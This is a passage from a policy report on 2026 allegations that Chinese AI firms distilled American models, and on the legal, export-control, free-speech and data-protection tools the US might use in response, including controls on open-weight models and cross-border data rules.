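The totals also include exchanges that were not training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, saving at least some of them for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had. But Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment, so it could have discarded most of them and still had plenty to train on.

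To identify the companies, Anthropic compared internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the computer systems behind them. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. Some of Moonshot's requests carried details that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

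This is good circumstantial evidence, but Anthropic has not released the records others would need to check it. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls on China. The US government has since backed many of its claims. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cyber security agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them.

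One official accusation, that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3, looks weaker. A senior White House official made it in July, according to Johnson (2026), *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. By then Fable 5 had been available for less than four weeks in total, because of the June order. In September Anthropic said Moonshot's campaign was aimed at its Opus models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it described was by Z.ai, which gave up because of the model's safeguards.

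None of the six companies named by the agencies replied to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro. American developers also copy each other. Elon Musk has admitted that xAI trained on output from OpenAI's models, according to *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026).

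### How much Chinese progress does it explain?

The three agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also wrote that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried to copy a model, but gives little indication of how much its own model improved.

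The best evidence on that question is Z.ai's failure to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 as planned. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said American companies' improved safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If that is right, Z.ai depended on distillation enough that the safeguards helped delay a major release. The evidence is thin because it concerns one model and rests on one anonymous source.

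Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. If that is true, some of Z.ai's progress comes from its own engineering.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro came much closer to American models on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's wider set. Distillation could explain the difference, because a developer collects answers for the skills it wants to improve. Tuning the model to public tests could also explain it, as could a combination of the two.

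Distillation probably gives Chinese developers a substantial boost in programming and reasoning, where they have concentrated their efforts, but it is less convincing as an explanation for all of their progress. A developer still has to train a large model on general text before another model's answers are much use, and that takes chips, data and skilled staff. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger starting models and more large-scale training by trial and error.

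### What providers can find out about their users

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore barred. Anthropic cites national security, but no US law requires the ban.

Providers combine rules like these with several kinds of check.

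| Control | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of supported countries | Where a connection or payment appears to come from | The user's real location, nationality or employer |
| Ownership ban | Who owns a customer that gives its real name and records | An owner behind a shell company or reseller |
| Identity check | That the account holder has a valid document | Who is paying that person, and why they want the answers |
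| Limit on use | How much one account is using | Whether many accounts belong to the same customer |
| Pattern detection | That many accounts are behaving alike | What they will do with the answers |

Anthropic does not check every user's identity, but it says its systems can require a check when they detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or a connection from China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

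Usage limits do not reliably separate distillers from heavy users. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account. A programmer who runs several AI agents all day could plausibly send that many. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six a day per account, which is too few for any useful limit to catch.

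Checking the account holder may also fail to identify who is asking the model questions. Anthropic says one of the Moonshot customers whose requests went to Claude was probably connected to the Chinese military. This person was analysing surveillance footage of an individual and thought they were using Moonshot's own model.

Providers can also make their answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so a copier gets fewer of the steps. The September advisory went further and suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and never know. This is a serious problem when the provider judges by patterns, since a hospital could act on a bad answer long before anyone noticed the mistake.

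### Could a provider sue?

Contract law is the simplest option. Providers commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models, and they can close an account for breaking the rule without going to court. Winning damages is much harder. The provider has to identify the customer behind a false name and then collect money from a company in China, where US judgments are difficult to enforce. The copier may also never have agreed to the terms. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic might have a claim against whoever sold the records, but its contract would not automatically bind the buyer.

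The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. It clearly covers someone who uses a stolen password or access key, but it fits a paying customer less well. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed authorised access under the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. If a customer lied about its identity, the provider could argue that it never authorised that company, but a court might see only a breach of the provider's terms.

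Trade-secret law works well against people who steal files. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 1,000 files about the company's AI computers, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Distillation is a harder case because providers sell their models' answers to almost anyone. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it.

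But the same Act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so a company that used fake accounts would be in a weaker position than one that signed up honestly. A provider could also argue that a huge collection of answers reveals something a single answer does not. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a case about a competitor that took insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. The provider probably has its best claim over the model's hidden reasoning, because it takes steps to keep that reasoning secret.

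Copyright is the weakest option. US law protects only works with a human author, so many answers may have no copyright, and providers often give customers any rights that do exist. A copyright claim is also awkward for developers that have trained on other people's writing. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint about distillation to the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. The cases differ because the settlement concerned how Anthropic got the books, but a strict rule against training on text without permission could still hurt American developers more than it helped them.

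The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that computer-fraud and trade-secret law are probably not enough to deal with large, coordinated campaigns linked to a state. The main obstacle is enforcement, because even a strong legal claim achieves little if the defendant and its money are in China.

### Blacklists, sanctions and bills

The government can act without winning a lawsuit in China, but so far it has mostly issued warnings. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups, most of them Chinese, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. Feith told the Senate in June that the administration had recognised the problem but had not acted to counter it.

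The most obvious tool is BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods and technology. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants BIS to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June a panel of officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

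A listing would probably do little to stop distillation directly. BIS put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, but the company still ran the campaigns that Anthropic and the three agencies described in 2026. The list restricts exports, and BIS's published guidance does not treat the use of a hosted model as an export. A listing can make chips harder to get, but Chinese companies already need licences for the most advanced ones.

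BIS did add Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, to the list on 23 November 2026, but it did not cite distillation. According to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, the stated reason was the risk that Apex would divert chips, which Alibaba denies it has ever done.

Financial sanctions could hurt more because they can stop banks and other companies from dealing with the target. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would authorise both sanctions and additions to the Entity List. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, says it would also require the government to assess foreign distillation of closed American models and publish a list of those responsible. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0, according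 to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

The bill had not become law by early December. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not name it among the three bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill.

Critics of H.R. 8283 say it relies too heavily on companies' terms of service to define the offence. Those terms differ between companies and can change at any time, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). A company could therefore help decide who faces federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The critics want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic copying. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company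 it names, and to protect open-source development and safety research.

These changes would make the bill fairer without weakening it much, because the campaigns Anthropic described mostly involved fraudulent accounts. The changes might make it harder to punish a company that only buys saved conversations, unless the bill also covered buyers who knew about the fraud.

The select committee's own proposal has a similar problem. It would define distillation as a controlled transfer of technology if the copier got around access controls, used false credentials or broke terms that forbid training a competing model. Because breaking the terms would be enough by itself, a Canadian start-up that openly paid for Claude and trained a small rival on its answers could fall under export controls without deceiving anyone.

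IAPS suggests using an existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal trade secrets. The government would not have to sue in China, but it would still need to show that a model's answers or hidden reasoning count as a trade secret.

A more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced it on 22 October 2026, and the House sent it to its science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The institute would have to publish the standards within a year of completing them, but the bill sets no deadline for completing them.

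## Can weights be controlled once they are published?

A developer that posts its model's weights on a public website does not need a US export licence. Once other people have copies, the government can still restrict the chips, hosting companies and technical help they use to run the model, but it can do very little about the copies themselves. Controls before publication would be far more effective, but they are also the hardest to justify under American free-speech law.

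### The exclusion for published material

The EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Posting it on a public website or putting it in an open library is enough. The exclusion also covers some material before publication, so an author can send a manuscript or dataset to a foreign journal's reviewers without a licence, as long as the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

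Whether weights meet the condition about further dissemination depends on the terms under which the developer releases them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the material. That plainly meets the condition, while weights that researchers can download only after promising not to share them do not. Models under licences that allow copying but forbid certain uses, such as weapons work, probably count as published, since the condition concerns sharing the material, not using it.

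The regulation also doesn't specify who must publish the weights. If a thief posted stolen weights online, an American who later sent a copy abroad could argue that the weights were already published. BIS might disagree, and the thief could still go to prison, but the weights would remain public.

BIS has narrowed the exclusion for published material before. Since 2020 it has kept control of certain gun-making files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool, even after someone posts them online. Weights are similar in that a computer can load them without anyone understanding them. BIS could write a similar exception for weights, but it would have little effect without a new licence requirement, because BIS has removed its control-list entry for weights.

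Publication ends most of the developer's control too. The developer can't close a user's account, fix a weak safeguard in copies people have downloaded, or see the prompts they enter. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Anyone with a fast connection could copy the file within the hour, so a takedown order issued the next day would come too late to prevent copying.

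The exclusion covers only what the developer published. If an American company trains an open-weight model further and keeps the result private, the EAR apply to the new weights.

### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control published code before. Until 1996 it classed most encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In 1994 the department let people export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in it, but required a licence for the same code on a disk, even though a foreigner with the book could type the code in.

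Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him to get a licence, and he sued in 1995. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case over encryption programs for a course website.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, but people still needed a licence to post the source code online. In his order, Clinton explained that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not because of any information it might convey.

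Bernstein won in a federal appeals court in May 1999. Two of the three judges found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. They held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens. Officials had no firm deadline, and applicants had no adequate way to appeal to a court. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, but it never decided the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code without prior review, provided they told the government where to find it.

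Junger won in a different appeals court that April. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They did not strike down the controls. They sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules, and noted that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech.

EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, says this history helped establish that "code is speech". That is right about source code, but neither appeals court decided whether the First Amendment protects code that only machines can read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

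Court rulings were only part of the reason the encryption controls ended. The Clinton administration relaxed them under pressure from American software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors. The encryption fight therefore gives supporters of open weights a good argument about foreign availability, but only a partial answer about the Constitution.

### Are weights speech?

A programmer can learn how a method works by reading source code, but can learn little by reading a trillion weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) relies on this difference to argue that weights function mainly as instructions for machines.

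An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of what they are made of and because they model expressive activity.

Neither argument settles whether the First Amendment protects weights. Nobody can read a video game's files either, but the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that the First Amendment protects games. But a game's makers write its story and dialogue, while a model's developer doesn't know what most users will ask it or what it will answer. The developer does shape the answers in training, for example by teaching the model to be polite or to refuse certain requests. Weights are probably both expressive and functional, and a court would have to decide how much each aspect matters.

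The law professor Alexander Tsesis raises another difficulty. He argues that machine-generated speech lacks the consciousness of a human speaker and that this affects whether the First Amendment covers it, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026). But the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. An American who wants to download a Chinese model could rely on that case, even if neither the model nor its Chinese developer has rights under the US Constitution.

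If a court decided that the First Amendment covers weights, it would then have to decide how strictly to review the restriction. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that courts will apply intermediate scrutiny or something similarly lenient, and notes that courts have upheld some restrictions even on source code.

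Suppose a rule forbids developers to publish the weights of any model that can build a complete exploit. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could argue that it wants to prevent cyberattacks and does not care what opinions the model expresses. A developer could reply that the rule also keeps people from using the model to translate novels or teach chemistry, but a stronger reply might be that the rule wouldn't work. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) requires the government to show that a rule reviewed under intermediate scrutiny would actually reduce the harm. The government would have trouble showing this if anyone could download a Chinese model with the same hacking ability, so the lag between open-weight and closed models would become evidence in the case.

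*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Requiring a licence to publish

Courts are more suspicious of licensing publication than of punishing it afterwards, because an official can suppress something by delaying a decision, and the public may never find out what it missed. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

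But punishing someone after the weights are published does little to contain them, because other people still have copies. To contain the weights, the government would have to act before publication, when its legal position is weakest.

The closest historical parallel is probably a 1979 case about the hydrogen bomb. A federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the bomb worked, because the harm from publication could be enormous and irreversible. About six months later, other publications printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people make biological weapons. But the government would need much stronger evidence than a general worry about AI, and an order blocking the model's release might not last long if someone abroad published a similar one.

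Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The newsletter Dog Shirt Daily, in *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, summarises the dilemma behind the proposal: export controls are currently the only realistic tool for restricting open weights, and they let officials act with few checks. If the government lost a court challenge to these controls, it could not regulate the publication of weights in the near term, and Congress might give up on writing a better law. If the government won, it would keep a power that could seriously damage the AI industry.

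In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out safeguards for systems that license speech. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time. If they want to forbid publication, they have to go to court, prove their case and get a quick ruling. For weights, a developer might submit its safety tests and be free to publish after 30 days unless a judge blocks publication. Under current export-control law, by contrast, an applicant has to wait for permission, and ECRA keeps most licensing decisions out of court.

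These safeguards would have drawbacks. Thirty days may not be enough to test a large model for dangerous biological knowledge, and the government might have to reveal sensitive evidence, though a judge could hear some of it in private.

The government could also argue that it doesn't need such strong safeguards. If Rozenshtein's view of weights is right, there is no general right to distribute them. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for parks did not need all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what speakers wanted to say. A licence that depends only on a model's hacking ability might be treated the same way.

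Some free-speech groups instead object that controls restrict speech. FIRE called even the June 2026 order on Anthropic's hosted models "a prior restraint or a licensing system", according to The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026). EFF opposes government restrictions on publishing unclassified software and says that free expression requires access to AI tools.

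Vagle's approach is still the most sensible one for a government that wants to license weights. Deadlines and court review would make bad decisions easier to correct and give the system a better chance of surviving if a court later ruled that weights are speech. But even a fair US licensing system would not stop Moonshot from publishing its next model in China.

### What export controls can still reach

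Before publication, the EAR apply to weights as they do to any other unpublished technology. BIS could, for example, require a licence when an American developer sends its weights to a foreign hosting company a week before launch.

After publication, the government has to act on the things people need to run the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, Khawam's main examples are the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models.

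The argument about customisation applies well to large or specialised projects. A military that wants a model for planning air defences may need engineers to train it on secret data, and BIS could use section 744.6 of the EAR to stop Americans from helping some of these users. But a criminal who wants to write convincing phishing emails can use the model without customising it.

The government could also try to control published weights through whoever hosts them. US law can reach American cloud companies and websites that offer models for download, but is much harder to apply to foreign data centres and users, according to Tech Policy Press. Because the EAR excludes published material, the government would need another legal basis to make an American website remove published weights. Sanctions law might not provide one, because its exemption for existing informational materials fits a published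 file better than a hosted model's future answers. Both the exclusion and the exemption reflect First Amendment values, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review.

Suppose a company in Osaka downloads Kimi K3, trains it on Japanese documents and runs it for local banks.

| Point of control | What the US government could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Very little, since Moonshot published the weights in China | All the copies |
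| Download site | Try to make an American site remove the file | Copies on foreign sites |
| Chips | Attach conditions to US-controlled chips in Japan | Chips outside US control |
| Hosting | Restrict American cloud companies | The Osaka company's own servers |
| Customisation | Restrict help from American engineers | Help from Japanese or Chinese engineers |

None of this would happen under current rules. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies to companies from restricted countries, and the Osaka company is Japanese. Even if Moonshot itself rented the chips in Japan, it could stay well below the rule's limit. If the 64 chips that Mozilla recommends for serving Kimi K3 were H100s, they would total about 1 million TPP, roughly a twelfth of the limit.

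BIS could add a condition barring the use of American chips to run certain Chinese models. But the Osaka company may have renamed its version by then, and a chip seller would be unlikely to recognise it. Rakuten launched a model in March 2026 as Japan's largest, and people discovered that it was built on DeepSeek V3 only when they looked at its configuration files, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

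The condition would also affect friendly governments. Japan's national AI programme helped pay for Rakuten's model and for another that the developer Abeja built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's flagship model and one from the city of Rio de Janeiro also use Qwen. Restricting American chips or services for these projects would give their owners a reason to buy Chinese ones. Sharma argues that Chinese companies already use free weights to attract customers for related paid products.

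Khawam's approach therefore works best against a dangerous user, such as a weapons laboratory that needs many chips or expert help. It isn't a realistic way to stop a published model from spreading.

### The benefits and risks of open weights

Open weights can make AI much cheaper. Any company with suitable servers can offer the same model, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The developer of a closed model faces less pressure to cut prices, because nobody else can host the model without the developer's permission.

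Users also get more control. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers and check what happens to them, and a university can adapt a model to a language that large developers neglect. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that restrictions would hurt American start-ups that chose open models for this control.

Customers who depend on a single provider can lose access to a model, as Anthropic's did when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A company running downloaded weights would not have lost access. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

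Researchers also benefit, because they can examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. They can't do this with a service that its provider keeps updating.

The same freedom creates the main risk, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and nobody can then restore them in every copy. Anthropic accepts that open weights widen access and strengthen competition in some uses, but it doubts that spreading powerful abilities will help defenders more than attackers. Its main example is biology, where a model might help someone make a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take far longer. The argument is weaker for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, but only if they act quickly.

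Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits commercially from restrictions on open ones. But its motives don't determine whether the concern about biology is valid, and the benefits of open models to start-ups don't remove that concern. The possible effects of open weights range from cheaper chatbots to a pandemic, which is too wide a range for one general verdict. In 2024 NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, proposed looking at marginal risk, which is the danger that publishing a particular model adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other tools. This is a better basis for a decision than whether a model is open. It would favour publishing most models, but there would be a strong case against publishing one that gave amateurs a new way to cause mass deaths.

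### The 2026 debate over American policy

The debate in Washington in 2026 was mostly about Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reported in August that some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models in retaliation for distillation. Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they cannot keep a Chinese model out.

More than 20 large technology companies and an association of 200 small ones urged the administration not to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, according to the Open Source Initiative. By November officials were discussing a milder rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not adopted it, according to Freedom Bunker's *It'll Mean That You're Not Retarded* (2026), which describes a Reuters report.

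Another reported idea would use the best Chinese open models as a reference point for American policy. The report relied on one anonymous source, so it is weak evidence of what officials planned. If the reference point were a limit, American developers could publish any model no more capable than the best Chinese one. This would add little risk, because people could already download an equally capable model.

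But the result would depend on who measured it, as the conflicting estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. American open models could also never take the lead. And if China told its developers to stop publishing their best models, the limit on American models would stop rising, giving Beijing some influence over what American companies could publish.

In September, Congress advanced a bill that would instead encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Just Security supports the general aim, arguing that shutting down American open-weight development might not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models.

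Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, thinks open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models, because a developer may struggle to earn back the cost of training if rivals can give away something nearly as good. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. In mid-2025, closed providers took nearly all the revenue on OpenRouter, which gives Ball's argument only limited support, although open models have improved a great deal since then.

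The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of each model's risks. Because taking part would be voluntary, testing before publication would raise fewer First Amendment problems than a compulsory licence. But the institute admits that there may not be many models good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

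Tech Policy Press argues that developers of open and closed models should have the same duty to reduce serious risks to an acceptable level, with neither a ban on open weights nor an exemption for them. This would be manageable for most models. For the most dangerous ones, the developer of a hosted model could rely on monitoring and account bans, while the developer of an open-weight model would have to make the weights safe before publishing them. If nobody knows how to do that, the duty would in practice keep those weights private.

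## Which data laws reach the information behind AI services?

Data laws regulate the personal information that goes into an AI model or comes out of it, but they mostly don't regulate the model itself. A model that can repeat its training data may be an exception. For example, a US company that knowingly sells the medical records of 20,000 Americans to a buyer in Beijing breaks federal law, and its managers could go to prison, but the company can usually let the same buyer use its AI model over the internet without an export licence.

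### Where the data goes

A model service handles training data, users' prompts and files, stored logs, and answers. Training data crosses a border when a developer buys foreign records or trains in a foreign data centre. Prompts and answers cross a border when the customer and the provider's computers are in different countries. Staff in one country can also have access to logs stored in another.

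The same information can pass through a chatbot's logs, training data and answers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that every chatbot developer it examined used customers' chats for training by default, and that some offered no way to opt out. A medical note that a doctor pastes into a chatbot could be logged that day, enter the next model's training data a few months later, and then reappear in an answer to someone else. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, describe a chatbot that reveals personal details from posts a user made under a pseudonym.

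### The Justice Department's data rule

The main US rule is the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect on 8 April 2025. It names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also restricts dealings with "covered persons". These include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, people who mainly live there, and foreign employees of covered companies.

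Citizenship matters much less under the data rule than it did in the June 2026 order to Anthropic. A Chinese citizen living in California normally counts as a US person. A Russian citizen living in Germany is a covered person only if they work for another covered person or the department has named them individually.

Most of the rule applies only to data in bulk, and the threshold depends on how sensitive the data is.

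| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | more than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's full set of proteins | more than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | more than 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | more than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | more than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | more than 10,000 people |
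| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | more than 100,000 people |

The count covers everything one US person or company gives one foreign recipient over 12 months. Removing names or encrypting the files does not lower it. If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest threshold applies. No minimum applies to location data from listed government sites, or to data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

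The rule bans data brokerage, which means selling or licensing data to someone who did not collect it from the people concerned. It also bans any covered deal that gives access to bulk genomic data. Contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are "restricted", which means a US company can go ahead with one if it meets security requirements designed to keep covered persons away from the data. The company must also have a written compliance programme, pay for an independent audit every year and keep records for ten years, according to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026).

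A US company that sells bulk data to a buyer in a friendly country must make the buyer promise not to resell it to a covered person. The rule applies even if the people whose data is sold consent. The department reasoned that the danger comes from the combined effect of many individual choices. It also compared the rule to export controls, which don't let companies decide whether to send sensitive technology to an adversary.

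But the rule has two large gaps for AI. It excludes data that is lawfully available to the public without restriction, including much of the web text that developers train on. It also does little about Americans who type their own symptoms into a Chinese chatbot. The chatbot's owner collects that information directly from them, so it isn't data brokerage. Each user is also a separate US person who supplies one person's data, so a Chinese company could probably collect health details from a million Americans without any of them reaching the threshold. The department said it might write further rules on services from companies linked to hostile states.

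### The 2024 Act on data brokers

Congress had already passed a narrower law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024. It bars data brokers from giving sensitive data about identifiable Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any entity those countries control, as Orrick explains in *FTC warns data brokers of possible violations of foreign adversary data protection* (2026).

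The Act has no volume threshold, so selling one person's genetic test results could break it. It also treats a company as foreign-controlled if someone based in one of the four countries owns 20 per cent of it, compared with 50 per cent in the Justice Department's rule. But a company is a data broker only if it sells data that it did not collect directly from the people concerned. The Act therefore does not cover a hospital that sends its own patients' notes to a chatbot, or a chatbot provider that collects its own users' prompts.

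### Changes and enforcement in 2026

The Justice Department's rule has changed very little. A May 2026 copy of the department's *Data Security* page listed only one amendment, an April 2025 correction to a cross-reference. The rule's definitions still included Venezuela in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Anderson and colleagues called enforcement "active" in August 2026, but the cases they describe are all private lawsuits.

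Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the rule, so they sue under federal wiretap law instead. That law normally lets a company record a communication if one party consents, unless the company records it in order to commit a crime or another wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to a covered person is such a wrong. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these cases, *Baker v. Index Exchange*, but did not decide whether the company had broken the rule. If the theory succeeds, a chatbot provider that passed users' conversations to a Chinese advertising company could face a class action even if the Justice Department did nothing.

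The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the 2024 Act. On 9 February 2026 it wrote to 13 data brokers that had offered information about whether people were in the armed forces, warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC didn't accuse anyone of a violation in the letters, according to Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfers Of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* (2026), though Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026) reported a concern that the brokers had unlawfully disclosed data. Florida's attorney general has also set up a unit to look into data practices involving China and other adversaries.

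### Chinese and European rules

China restricts data leaving the country too. Under March 2024 rules from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, a company needs a government security assessment to send the personal information of more than a million people abroad in a calendar year. For sensitive information, such as health records, the threshold is 10,000 people. Below these thresholds, the company can usually sign a standard contract with the recipient or get a certificate instead. Data that the government classes as "important" needs an assessment in any quantity. So does any personal information that an operator of critical infrastructure sends abroad, though there are exemptions for things like booking a foreign hotel.

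Unlike the US rule, which singles out six countries, China's rules apply to transfers to any country. They also cover companies that send their own customers' data abroad, so they apply to many ordinary chatbot contracts that the 2024 US Act does not cover.

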